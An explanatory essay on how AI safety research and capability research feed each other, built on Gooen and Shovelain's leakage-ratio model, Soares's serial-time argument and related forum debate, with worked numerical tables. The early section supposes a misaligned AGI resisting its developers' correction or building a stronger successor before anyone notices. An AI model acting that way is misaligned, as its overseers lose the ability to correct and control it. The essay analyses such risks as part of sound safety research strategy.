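# Spillover between AI capabilities research and AI safety research, and its effect on the race to build AI

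## Two kinds of research and the order in which they finish

Capability research makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply, for example through a better training method or a faster chip. Safety research makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm at a given level of capability. The definition holds capability fixed because a weaker system is usually less dangerous too, and nobody needs safety research to build one.

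Research on AI capabilities often advances AI safety research as a side effect, and the reverse is also true. This effect is called spillover. Whether people can build a safe version of a very powerful AI before somebody builds an unsafe one depends partly on how much spillover there is in each direction, compared with how much work remains in each kind of research.

The powerful AI in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Gooen and Shovelain define in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* as an AI that could perform all the intellectual tasks a human can. The fear is that such a system will be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not endorse. When a current chatbot misbehaves, its developer can usually withdraw and retrain it. A misaligned AGI might be able to resist that, or to help build a stronger successor before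 anyone noticed the problem.

Knowing how to build an AGI is different from knowing how to make one safe, and researchers may learn one before the other. If capability research finishes first, somebody can switch on an AGI before anyone knows how to give it the intended goals. If safety research finishes first, the builder can choose whether to use its results.

People disagree about how much the order matters. Gooen and Shovelain assume that if the knowledge needed for any AGI is complete before the knowledge needed for a safe one, the result will be an unsafe AGI. In the discussion under their paper, one participant called this its most controversial assumption and hoped it was false, since people who had a long time to work with an AGI as it developed could finish the safety work late. Another replied that an AI could cause disaster without improving itself within moments, if it reached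 dangerous levels in the weeks, months or even years a human team would need to check its motives. That reply seems right, and it softens the original assumption without removing it. Safety research can finish a little late, provided people can still correct the system when it does.

Competition makes safety research more likely to finish late. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. They are in a race when each tries to reach the next level first and expects to lose by slowing down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes that pressure and adds that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research itself.

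In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disclosed that his company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that six weeks is very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A day later, Lifland (2026) answered in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the field is more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI. If he is right, capability research is on course to finish before safety research by far more than any one company's lead. Amodei thinks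 the right choices can make the risks very small. Nobody has measured how much safety work remains.

### One word for three flows

Suppose a team builds a tool that detects when a language model is guessing by reading its internal activity. The team wants it for safety, because a model that confidently gives a nurse an invented dose could kill someone. But a developer can use the same tool to make the model retry doubtful answers or look up the facts before the user sees anything. This makes the product more accurate, and lets it complete longer tasks because fewer early mistakes spoil the later steps. Whether the team's work was good for the world depends on how much it advanced safety and how much it advanced capabilities, and on which kind of progress was scarcer.

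People use "spillover" for at least three things that could happen next.

Safety research can advance capabilities, as when the guess detector improves a product. Safety researchers worry most about spillover in this direction, because their own work can bring AGI closer.

Progress can also flow from capability research to safety. The guess detector might work poorly on a small model, which holds little information about how reliable its answers are, and well on a larger one. A commenter called jessicat made an early argument for this flow, also in the discussion under Gooen and Shovelain's paper. Jessicat argued that safety research mostly consists of turning the problem of safe AGI into an ordinary AGI problem. For example, a proposed safe design might run on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. If the design worked, which jessicat was not sure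 it would, every later advance in reinforcement learning would presumably help the safe system as well.

The last flow runs from one firm to its rivals, which read its papers, hire its staff or see from its products what is possible. This is closer to what economists mean by "spillover". The knowledge reaches new owners but stays the same kind of knowledge, so whether the flow is good or bad for safety depends on what spreads. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) justifies Anthropic's existence partly by arguing that other companies adopt safety methods it has published. He also concedes the harmful kind of spillover, writing that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field."

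These flows can combine, and confusing them leads to mistakes in arguments about publication. If the team publishes its guess detector, a rival can use the paper to make its own model both safer and more capable. If the team keeps the tool private, the rival gets neither benefit, but the team's own employer still gets both. Secrecy blocks the flow between firms but not the flow from safety to capabilities inside the firm that did the work.

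### Where the idea came from

The worry that capabilities research will finish before safety research is older than OpenAI or Anthropic. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and used the name "Friendly AI" for AI that benefits people and does not harm them. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) argues that more computing power lowers the intelligence a researcher needs to build an AI, because raw computation can replace insight, but does not lower the intelligence needed to invent a workable theory of friendliness. Yudkowsky pictured the difficulty of building AI as a line that sinks each year towards a row of peaks, which stand for the best current projects. AI arrives when the line touches the tallest peak. He thought that with vast computing power "any good hacker" might build one,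 and that with still more, somebody might do it by accident.

Because time favours unsafe AI, Yudkowsky concluded that it would be best to create Friendly AI soon after AI first becomes computationally feasible, and he argued against slowing the work down. This conclusion was tenable partly because he expected friendliness to add little work. Once a theory existed, he thought, programmers would spend at most a tenth as many hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI, and a project that skipped it would gain little. In 2015, Gooen and Shovelain thought people were probably much further from understanding safe AGI than from understanding AGI. These views do not strictly contradict each other, since Yudkowsky's estimate covers only the programming, and he allowed that the theory might need great depth of understanding. But if Gooen and Shovelain are right, there is far more reason to fear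 a race, because a careful project must do extra research that a careless one can skip.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general principle differential technological development. In *Existential risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, and that a ban will sometimes be violated. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but with a machine that copies itself in the wild, a single breach could be fatal. People can still affect how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. In biotechnology, that meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before biological weapons.

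Bostrom put superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, on the list of technologies to hurry. He reasoned that a superintelligence could help people handle the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same comparison the year before. People commonly applied the principle within AI only later, seeking to hold back capability research and hurry safety research. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues note in *differential technology development preprint on the concept* that discussion of the principle stayed within a limited community. They credit the idea to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but it dates from 2002.

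Safety research and capability research are harder to tell apart than vaccines and weapons, and the people who worked on Friendly AI ran into this problem early. The prevailing view at the Singularity Institute was that nobody could add safety to a finished AI, so a theory of safe AI had to settle basic questions of design. Another group could then use those answers to build an AGI without safety, with much less effort. Critics asked why the institute kept anything secret, when it presumably wanted others to use its safety methods. The institute's answer was to discuss low-risk questions openly and to decide on riskier results case by case.

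That policy depends on telling risky results from harmless ones and on keeping secrets over time. The commenter jessicat was willing to rely heavily on secrecy, proposing that researchers develop enough AGI capability for a safe system, publish nothing about it, and avoid running an unsafe system in the meantime. One of the paper's two authors replied that tools for building an AGI would frighten him even in the hands of a safety group, and that he doubted anyone could keep them secret for more than about 20 years. The paper quantified the question by asking how much capability progress a safety project can release per unit of safety progress before it does more harm than good.

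### Slowing everything, and speeding all safety work

According to EA Forum's *Differential progress*, Bostrom offered differential development as an alternative to slowing technological progress as a whole. It also differs from funding every project labeled as safety research. To illustrate the difference, suppose capability research needs 10 more years to make an AGI possible, and safety research needs 15 to make a safe one possible.

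| Change | Years until any AGI is possible | Years until a safe AGI is possible | Finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15 | Capability, by 5 years |
| All AI research runs at half speed | 20 | 30 | Capability, by 10 years |
| More safety research, with large spillover to capabilities | 6 | 12 | Capability, by 6 years |
| More safety research, with little spillover | 9 | 8 | Safety, by 1 year |
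| Slower capability research, safety research unchanged | 16 | 15 | Safety, by 1 year |

Halving the speed of all research doubles the wait, but capability research still finishes before safety research. The extra decade might be worth having, for instance to negotiate treaties. On these numbers, the safety programme with large spillover is worse than doing nothing, because it shortens the safety work by three years and the capability work by four, which widens the gap and brings AGI sooner. Differential development succeeds only in the last two rows.

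Slowing only capability research therefore fits Bostrom's principle, although he introduced the principle as an alternative to slowing technology in general. Amodei (2026) also proposes slowing capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so that risk prevention can keep up.

However, the bottom row depends on two assumptions that may be false. The first is that safety researchers lose nothing when better models arrive later, which is doubtful if they need those models for their experiments. The second is that the difficulty of building AGI stays the same during the slowdown. Yudkowsky expected public disapproval to slow AI research but barely slow the growth of computing power, in which case the remaining capability work would shrink during the slowdown.

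He also objected that if a society treats AI research as irresponsible or outlaws it, the most advanced project is more likely to belong to a fringe group or a rogue state that cares less about safety. If a slowdown bound only the careful developers, the careless ones would still determine the capability date, and the safety date could slip if the careful ones were doing most of the safety research.

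## The leakage ratio: how much capability progress safety work can afford to release

The comparison above started from the number of years each kind of research still needs. Gooen and Shovelain calculated those years from the amount of research left and how fast people do it. They built one model for judging a single project and another for planning a whole safety programme. They put no real estimates into either, so all the numbers below are illustrative.

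### A limit for a single project

Let F be the safety research still needed for a safe AGI, and G the capability research still needed for any AGI. Gooen and Shovelain call F divided by G the friendliness ratio, f. If 2,000 units of safety research and 200 units of capability research remain, f is 10. Researchers then have to do ten units of safety research for every unit of capability research to finish both at the same time.

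A project's leakage ratio, α, is the capability progress it releases to AGI developers per unit of safety progress it makes. In the model, a project helps only if α is below 1/f. If f is 10, it must release less than a tenth of a unit of capability progress for each unit of safety progress.

The rule follows from subtraction. If a project adds x units of safety research and releases y units of capability research, F − x and G − y remain. The ratio of remaining safety research to remaining capability research falls only if y/x is less than G/F, which is 1/f. Suppose 2,000 units of safety research and 200 of capability research remain, a ratio of 10. A project that adds 100 units of safety research and releases 5 of capability research lowers the ratio to 9.7. If it releases 20 instead, the ratio rises to 10.6, and everyone else has to do more safety research for each unit of capability research.

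Gooen and Shovelain imagine an organisation using this limit to choose among three projects:

| Project | Safety research per unit of capability research | Leakage ratio | Below the limit of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat simulation | 6 | 0.17 | No |
| Mathematics paper | 11 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Technical advocacy for friendly AI | 14 | 0.07 | Yes |

The rat simulation yields six times as much safety research as capability research and still does harm. If only 20 units of capability research remained instead of 200, f would be 100, and even a paper with 20 units of safety research and 1 of capability research would do harm. In a 2023 comment under *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a post on alignment research that also has harmful uses, Shovelain said the paper's contribution was to consider a project's effect on the research that remains, not only the ratio of safety to capability progress it makes.

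The larger f is, therefore, the stricter the limit. If f were 0.5, a project could release nearly two units of capability research per unit of safety research and still pass. Gooen and Shovelain accepted the view in the literature of the time that f is well above 1. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offered a reason in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Engineers who write autopilot software need guarantees about how it will behave, so they choose a very different architecture from engineers who want to solve a problem with the least design effort. He thought the fastest route to AGI was probably a massive kluge, meaning a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work. He called the analogy imperfect. It supports a value of f above 1 but doesn't establish whether f is 2 or 100.

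A commenter on Gooen and Shovelain's paper described how f could be below 1. Suppose a single insight shows researchers how to build an AGI and makes it obvious how to align it. Without the insight, they could build one only by combining many unrelated tricks. The safe route would then be shorter. This is possible, but nobody in the discussion offered evidence that such an insight exists.

### Who receives the research

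Two teams can do identical work and have different leakage ratios, because capability research counts as leakage only if it reaches the group that eventually builds an AGI. Gooen and Shovelain concluded that safety organisations could share risky results with each other, as long as the results didn't spread further. They also hoped that results would spread slowly if safety researchers and AGI researchers read different literatures. That hope doesn't apply to a safety team inside a frontier developer, whose colleagues may build the AGI.

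How much capability progress safety research releases also depends on its topic. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon, 2023) applies Shovelain's ideas to interpretability, the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs. Mckernon considers it much safer to study what an AI values than how it plans, because developers can use findings about its planning to make it plan better. He also prefers methods that make an AI understandable to people over methods that make it understandable to an AI, since a system that understands itself can improve itself more easily. Some studies are so narrow that they probably release very little capability progress, such as a detailed account of how one small network does modular arithmetic. He suggests sharing riskier findings only with selected people.

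This advice helps a researcher rank topics, but it doesn't show whether the best topic has a leakage ratio below 1/f, because Mckernon gives no leakage figures. He also says that commercial researchers probably far outnumber safety researchers in this field and may do the same work anyway. If they would have made a discovery a year later, a safety researcher who publishes it has brought it forward by only a year, so counting the whole discovery as leakage overstates the harm.

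### How much a safety programme must produce each year

Even if every safety project passes this test, the world can still be on course for an unsafe AGI, because other people keep doing capability research. In their other model, Gooen and Shovelain imagined a group, called a venture, whose job is to make sure safety research finishes first.

Suppose the venture produces Fᵢ units of safety research a year and releases Gᵢ units of capability research, while the rest of the world produces Fₑ and Gₑ. The two finishing times are:

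Years until a safe AGI is possible = F / (Fᵢ + Fₑ)

Years until any AGI is possible = G / (Gᵢ + Gₑ)

The venture succeeds if its safety research finishes sooner. Multiplying out and dividing by G turns that requirement into:

Fᵢ + Fₑ > f(Gᵢ + Gₑ)

Moving the outside safety research to the other side leaves what the venture itself has to produce:

Fᵢ > (fGₑ − Fₑ) + fGᵢ

This is the equation of a straight line. The bracketed term is the amount of safety research the venture must exceed each year even if it releases no capability research. Each unit of capability research it releases raises that amount by f units.

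In Gooen and Shovelain's example, f is 10 and outside safety research is small enough to ignore. A venture that releases nothing needs 100 units of safety research a year, ten times the world's output of AGI research. If its leakage ratio is 0.05, it needs 200 units, twenty times that output. Gooen and Shovelain called these numbers "a bit depressing".

The condition is easier to read in simpler letters, which are not the paper's own. Let s be all the safety research that anyone does in a year, α its average leakage ratio, and g the capability research that comes from everywhere else. Capability research then advances by g + αs a year, and safety research finishes first when:

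s(1 − fα) > fg

The left side is the safety research that remains after offsetting its own leakage, and the right side is the amount needed to keep pace with everyone else's capability research.

Suppose 2,000 units of safety research and 200 units of capability research remain, with g at 10 and α at 0.05. Then fα is 0.5, so half of all safety research goes to making up for leakage, and s has to exceed 200 for safety research to finish before AGI becomes possible. At 240 units a year, safety research takes 8.3 years and AGI becomes possible after 9.1. If the rate is 180 units a year, AGI becomes possible after 10.5 years, but safety research takes 11.1.

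More leakage raises the requirement slowly at first and then very steeply:

| Leakage ratio | Safety research needed each year | Years until both finish at exactly that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 100 | 20 |
| 0.05 | More than 200 | 10 |
| 0.08 | More than 500 | 4 |
| 0.09 | More than 1,000 | 2 |
| 0.10 | No amount is enough | – |

In the last row, α reaches 1/f. The left side of the condition is then zero, so hiring more people doesn't help. At 1,000 units a year, safety research would take 2 years and AGI would arrive in 1.8. At 10,000 units a year, safety research would take 0.2 years, and AGI would still arrive about 17 hours before it was done.

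With no safety research, outside developers would need 20 years to make an AGI possible. The programme that produces 240 units a year wins its race, but its leakage shortens that time to 9.1 years. That leaves about 11 fewer years for anything else people needed to do before AGI.

Waiting makes the limit stricter. Suppose nobody does any safety research for ten years while outside capability research continues at 10 units a year. By then, 100 units of capability research remain, f has risen from 10 to 20, and the limit on leakage has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05. A programme with a leakage ratio of 0.05 could have succeeded at the start with a little over 200 units of safety research a year, but if it started after the ten-year wait it would fail however much research it did each year.

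### Two answers to whether a project helps

Suppose the world produces 20 units of safety research and 10 units of capability research a year, again with 2,000 and 200 remaining. A team proposes a project that would add 10 units of safety research and release 3 units of capability research.

| | Without the project | With the project |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research left, divided by capability research left | 10 | 10.10 |
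| Years until a safe AGI is possible | 100 | 99.5 |
| Years until any AGI is possible | 20 | 19.7 |
| Years by which safety research finishes late | 80 | 79.8 |

The project worsens the remaining ratio because it does only 3.3 units of safety research per unit of capability research, and the world needs ten. It still narrows the gap in finishing times because the world currently does only two. At current rates, the project saves half a year of safety research and three-tenths of a year of capability research, so the gap shrinks by 0.2 years.

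If f is 10 and all that matters is which research finishes first, narrowing the gap has no value, because safety research still finishes about 80 years late. Safety research would have to go enormously faster to finish in time, and the project makes that slightly harder by leaving less time. Even with no further leakage, the rate of safety research needed for a tie rises from 100 to 101 units a year.

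But nobody knows f. A commenter under Gooen and Shovelain's paper argued that research still helps if its ratio of safety to capability research is higher than the world average. If the world produces 2 units of safety research for every 3 of capability research, a project that produces 3 units of safety research and 4 of capability research could change the outcome if a safe AGI takes slightly more than two-thirds as much research as an unsafe one.

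This is a good argument, because one project can change whether safety or capability research finishes first only when the two are nearly tied. In a near tie, the world is already doing safety and capability research in nearly the proportion it needs, so the two tests agree. In the example, f would then be close to 2, and the team's project would pass both. A researcher who expects current rates to continue can therefore compare a project with the world average, which people could at least try to measure. A researcher who thinks f is high and expects governments or companies to change those rates drastically has more reason to use 1/f, since leakage leaves them less time to do so.

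### What the models assume

Gooen and Shovelain list five assumptions, of which the last two apply only to the venture:

1. A certain amount of research is enough to create an unfriendly AGI.
2. A certain amount of research is enough to create a friendly one.
3. If the research for an unfriendly AGI is complete first, the result is an unfriendly AGI; otherwise it is a friendly one.
4. The rates of research stay fairly constant.
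5. Research inside the venture and research outside it do not affect each other's rates.

They also assume that units of safety and capability research are directly comparable, but don't define either precisely. The units stand for how significant a result is, not the effort behind it. One critic thought this made the model resemble a video game in which players collect research points, and asked how anyone could measure F or G. A defender replied that the critic would not have thought to ask that question without the model.

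The units are less of a problem than they look. Multiplying f by α gives the share of the remaining capability research that a project completes, divided by its share of the remaining safety research. The team's project above does 1.5% of the capability research and 0.5% of the safety research, so it fails the 1/f test whatever the units are. The test doesn't require anyone to decide how many safety theorems equal one faster training method, but it does require knowing what fraction of each kind of research is left. That is just as hard, so the critic's question still has no answer.

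The amounts of research needed may also not be fixed. Yudkowsky expected growing computing power to reduce the insight needed to build an AI, so G can fall even when nobody does any research. If cheaper computing removes 5 units a year from the remaining capability research, the programme with 240 units of safety research a year loses, because AGI becomes possible after 7.4 years instead of 9.1. G can also rise. One commenter suggested that researchers who learn how dangerous AI could be might delay building or running the riskiest systems.

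Assuming constant rates is too favourable to the safety programme if capability research is growing faster than safety research. If g starts at 10 and doubles every four years, while safety research stays at 240 units a year, AGI becomes possible after about 6.5 years, nearly two years before the safety research is complete. If all the rates grew in proportion, everything would happen sooner but in the same order.

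The assumption that the venture and the outside world don't affect each other seems the least realistic of the five, since researchers read each other's papers in order to use them. If the 3 units released by the team's project also permanently sped up outsiders' work from 10 units a year to 10.5, the project would widen the gap by 0.7 years instead of narrowing it by 0.2. Influence can also be helpful. Technical advocacy, which has the lowest leakage ratio of the three example projects, presumably works by persuading outside researchers to do something different, which the venture model doesn't account for.

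Capability research can also help safety researchers. A commenter under *MIRI's technical research agenda* argued that safety and capability have to develop together, and said they had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. If so, some outside capability research also speeds up safety research, and the condition needs another term, β, for the safety progress that each unit of capability progress produces.

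### If safety becomes a capability problem

The commenter jessicat was Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI research fellow. She hoped to reduce safe AGI to an ordinary AGI problem and expected the reduction to take less work than building AGI itself, so she doubted that safety research is the bigger job.

One way to look for such a reduction is to ask how to build a safe AI on a computer with unlimited power, then restate the answer using only abilities that a real AGI might have. The discussion under *MIRI's technical research agenda* compares this to computer chess, where Claude Shannon's theoretical work on how a machine could play was great progress even though practical programs needed real computers. Taylor thought nobody had worked on this safety problem enough to rule out that 20 highly competent "mathematician-philosophers" could solve it in 20 years. If the reduction turned out to be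 much harder than AGI, which Taylor thought not too likely, the paper's model would be mostly accurate, though it leaves out that some research can only happen in sequence.

The authors replied that F stands for the research needed to find a reliable reduction. If the reduction is easy, F is small and a venture hardly has to worry about leakage. Any extra capabilities that the safe design needs also count towards F.

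Taylor accepted that the framework could accommodate this, and described the work in two stages. Researchers first find the reduction, which is fairly quick and releases little. They then develop the capabilities that the safe design needs, which Taylor expected to exceed what an unsafe AGI needs. Suppose that at the start of this second stage, the safe design needs 220 units of capability research and an unsafe AGI needs 200. The friendliness ratio is then 1.1, so the limit on leakage is high, at 0.91. But the second stage consists of capability research, and if the researchers publish all of it, everyone else gains a unit for each unit they complete. α is then 1, and others reach the 200 units needed for an unsafe AGI before the researchers reach 220.

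If they kept half of it secret, α would be 0.5. With outside capability research at 10 units a year, they would succeed with a little over 24 units a year, far below the hundreds in the earlier examples. This is why Taylor emphasized secrecy so strongly. The only alternative, which Taylor found implausible, was to know enough to build a friendly AI without knowing enough to build a "paperclip maximizer", the standard example of an AI that pursues a worthless goal at everyone's expense.

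So the objection changes the model's advice but doesn't refute the model. With a high f, the main difficulty is producing enough safety research, while in Taylor's version it is keeping a nearly finished AGI secret, which the authors doubted anyone could do for long. Gooen suggested starting with the easy projects that need no secrecy, then choosing ones that yield a lot of safety research for each dangerous result the group has to hide.

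### If safety research finishes slightly late

It was Gooen himself who hoped the third assumption was false, and he thought the model would not be very useful in that case.

That may be too harsh, because his model can include a grace period during which people can still correct an AGI after somebody builds it. The programme with 180 units of safety research a year finished 0.6 years late, so a grace period of just over seven months would be enough for it to succeed. A grace period also removes the absolute barrier at 1/f. At a leakage ratio of 0.1 and 1,000 units of safety research a year, the programme finishes a little over two months late. Under the original assumption, that is as bad as finishing 80 years late, but with a three-month grace period the programme succeeds.

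The assumption is also too optimistic in one respect, since a developer in a hurry can ignore safety research that is already complete.

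## Why a favourable ratio may not be enough

Most practical safety research speeds up capabilities at least a little, so a rule against all leakage would forbid most of it. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* (2023) argues for grading projects instead of sorting them into safe and dangerous. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. People had argued about whether RLHF was safety or capabilities research, and the post calls it both. It objects that RLHF does a lot to make a model fit to sell but not much to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

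### Counting the research that follows

A contributor to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, proposed judging a research agenda by the later work it makes possible. Under this proposal, a result counts if it is good enough to get a name and somebody then builds on it or applies it to a real system.

Suppose interpretability researchers discover and name an odd behaviour inside a language model. Noticing the behaviour does not yet count as a path. One later paper extends the finding and another uses it to predict the model's outputs, which makes two safety paths. Then somebody exploits the behaviour to cut training time, and somebody else designs a faster way to get the same effect. These are two capability paths, so the ratio of safety to capability paths is 1 to 1.

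The proposal compares this ratio with the ratio for all research to date. Its author guessed that capability research had about 100 times as many paths as safety research, but used a more optimistic figure of 10 in the examples. Even with that figure, a project that opens nine capability paths for one safety path improves the overall ratio. The author had never seen a safety proposal that looked likely to do worse than ten to one, and concluded that safety research is almost always worth the risk.

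This test is a version of the comparison with the world average, and oddly, it permits more leakage the further capability research gets ahead. If there were 1,000 capability paths for every safety path, a project that opened 900 capability paths for each safety path would pass. Gooen and Shovelain's limit instead becomes stricter as the remaining capability research shrinks.

The author admits that the count treats minor papers and breakthroughs alike and leaves out time. The second problem seems more serious, because some research takes years however many people work on it.

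### Soares's argument about serial time

Nate Soares of MIRI occasionally heard researchers say that their work was good on balance because it advanced safety more than capabilities. In *a note about differential technological development*, he argues that most such work does more harm than good. He illustrates this with a simplified model:

1. Making an AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research.
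2. Of these, 900 come in five-year chunks that people can work on in parallel. 180 people could finish them in five years. More realistically, 1,800 people would need ten years, because only a tenth of them would do the job correctly, and only half the time.
3. The other 100 person-years form four chunks of 25 years each. Different people can work on the four chunks at once, but nobody can finish any of them in less than 25 years.
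4. AGI is 26 years away.

Suppose a project completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work and brings AGI two years closer. AGI then arrives after 24 years instead of 26, a year before the four long chunks are finished. Without the project, they would have been finished a year before AGI.

Yet the project has an excellent ratio. It does 90% of the safety research and uses up less than 8% of the time before AGI. If capability research advances at a steady rate, the project's leakage is almost 12 times smaller than the limit of 1/f. Hiring more people afterwards doesn't help, because no number of people can finish a 25-year chunk in the 24 years left.

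The same trade can be a good one if the numbers are different. Safety research is complete when the slower of its two parts is complete. The serial part takes 25 years, and the parallel part takes 900 years divided by the number of people doing it well:

| Years until AGI | People doing the parallel work well | Safety research without the project | Safety research with the project |
|---|---|---|---|
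| 26 | 180 | 1 year early | 1 year late |
| 26 | 30 | 4 years late | 1 year late |
| 40 | 180 | 15 years early | 13 years early |
| 40 | 20 | 5 years late | 13 years early |

The project causes the failure in the first row and prevents a failure in the last row. So Soares also needs to show that serial work is the bottleneck and that little time remains.

He supports the bottleneck claim with examples from the history of mathematics and physics. He doubts that anyone could have produced something like Einstein's general relativity, or Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, without spending years alone rebuilding the basic concepts. Fields also tend to develop around slightly wrong concepts until a new generation knows enough to replace them. If AI safety needs three such replacements, he thinks completing them in 25 years would be fast.

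Soares expects very little time for safety research once AGI is near. He thinks several groups will probably make the key discoveries at about the same time, cybersecurity is poor, and excited people will convince themselves that it is fine to go ahead. He imagines a capabilities researcher replying that even a few calendar years would then contain many more researcher-years, because the best minds will join the safety effort once they have a misaligned AI to study. Soares answers that this assumes safety doesn't need much serial research.

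Soares accepts some leakage from safety research. He counts observing the behaviour of current models as mostly parallel work, and developing a theory of minds or optimisation as mostly serial. He is therefore much more willing to accept leakage from obscure theoretical research, provided the researchers avoid publishing large advances. He concedes that if obscure research does bring AGI closer, it could do so by a lot, whereas somebody else would probably have come up with the same mainstream idea a few months or years later.

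### Whether the slow work needs better models

Some of the serial work may be impossible to start without more capable AI. A commenter under Soares's post gave an example from image recognition. Small networks trained on handwritten digits learn filters that people can't interpret, but the filters of much deeper networks trained on photographs mostly make sense. Learning to interpret networks might take many sequential steps, and a researcher with only the small network could hardly begin.

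The result of Soares's model can reverse when safety research has to wait for a better AI model. Suppose one of the 25-year chunks of research can't begin until that AI model exists, and ordinary progress will produce it in three years. If AGI is 26 years away, the chunk finishes two years after AGI arrives. If a project produces the AI model now and brings AGI half a year closer, the chunk finishes half a year before AGI arrives.

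Another commenter doubted that much safety work can be done in a long sequence independent of capabilities work. The commenter compared AI to nuclear fusion, where people can't do much safety research separately from working out how a reactor will operate. In this view, theorists who never test their ideas on a working system can't find their mistakes. That danger is real, but it is a clearer reason to run experiments on existing models than to build stronger ones.

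Others questioned the figure of 25 years. They argued that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineers can divide up their work much more easily, as rapid technological progress in wartime suggests. Someone replied that engineers need a well-specified problem, and that nobody yet knew how to align an AGI even in principle. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether finding out how would take 25 years or five. Soares chose his numbers for illustration, and nobody in the discussion offered better ones.

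Building AGI may also require some steps to be done in sequence. If the slowest component takes 26 years regardless of progress on the rest, safety research that only helps developers with their parallel work doesn't bring AGI closer. The commenter who raised this point suspected that Soares thought few serial steps remained before AGI, in which case it wouldn't reassure him.

Finally, a practical craft of alignment might be good enough for the next generation of models, even without a complete theory, and those models could then help people align the generation after that. The commenter who proposed this called it "alignment escape velocity" and said it would probably require an agreement not to build AI more powerful than people know how to align.

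*differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* contains a later version of the idea. Greenblatt and Stastny want AI to be able to automate safety research earlier, relative to when it reaches more dangerous capabilities. If such systems could do conceptual work much faster than people, 25 years of human thought might fit into far fewer calendar years, and Soares's third premise would fail. But the systems would need to be good at AI research in general, which is also what a developer needs to reach AGI sooner. Greenblatt and Stastny accept that some general acceleration might be unavoidable. A critic who thought the proposal was a bad idea still praised them for stating this drawback openly.

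### What a result unlocks

Charlie Steiner, in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, compares research to the technology tree in a strategy game, where each discovery makes others possible. The far end of the tree has several kinds of superintelligent AI, some safe and some unsafe. As soon as anyone unlocks one, the hastiest researchers start building it, so the aim is to unlock a safe one first. Some of the other players want to discover as much as possible, others want profitable products, and others head for the nearest superintelligence, safe or unsafe.

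In this game, the value of a result depends on what people already know and what the other players will do. Steiner calls a technology good if, given those conditions, getting it without doing the research would improve the chance of reaching safe AI first.

Suppose a team finds a way to keep AI systems reliable in unfamiliar situations. Safety researchers could use it to make sure an AI keeps its intended goals outside the laboratory, and companies could use it to build agents that work unsupervised for months. It would save four years for any group ready to use it.

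In case A, the safety researchers are ready, but the companies don't have enough chips to use the result. In case B, the companies are ready, but the safety researchers still lack a theory of which goals to give the AI.

| | Years until safe AGI | Years until unsafe AGI | Finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, without the result | 12 | 10 | Unsafe, by 2 years |
| Case A, with the result | 8 | 10 | Safe, by 2 years |
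| Case B, without the result | 9 | 10 | Safe, by 1 year |
| Case B, with the result | 9 | 6 | Unsafe, by 3 years |

The discovery and its possible uses are the same in both cases, but the cases differ in who can act on it first. In case B the team might keep the result secret, though Steiner expects secrets to lose their value quickly. He thinks researchers should mostly avoid work that would be bad for others to know about, unless they only learn this after starting.

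Nobody has an accurate map of the real tree. Steiner suggests sketching the part that a project is likely to affect and writing short stories about who might use it. He worries more about safety research that unlocks an entirely new ability than about research that makes existing products 5% better.

One more paper by a safety researcher may make a difference to capability research, even though the field is so large. Steiner estimated that roughly 300,000 people work on AI and 300 on alignment. But ICML 2022, a leading machine learning conference, had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper would be a fiftieth of that year's work. Most of the 50 also dealt with present-day applications. He guessed that only about ten comparable efforts were relevant to superintelligence, which would make a safety researcher's contribution quite large. That guess is rough, but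 it is plausible that people who take AGI seriously choose problems that matter for AGI, and that their results are therefore more useful for building one.

### Who receives it

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effect depends on the people who receive it. An obedient AI will help a user write code for an unsafe AGI, and a truthful one will answer that user's questions correctly.

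Critch doesn't assume that moving faster is always worse. He was happy with how quickly OpenAI released GPT-4, because it helped the public understand what AI could do. He advises working out how the people around a project will use it, and offers no simpler rule.

His examples mostly involve safety research that helps somebody build AGI. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe a harder case, in which safety research can do damage without making any model more capable. Alignment methods make a model behave as somebody intends, so a censor can use them too. A developer can remove material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or block its answers as it produces them. Each method can hide information about a massacre as well as instructions for making a bomb.

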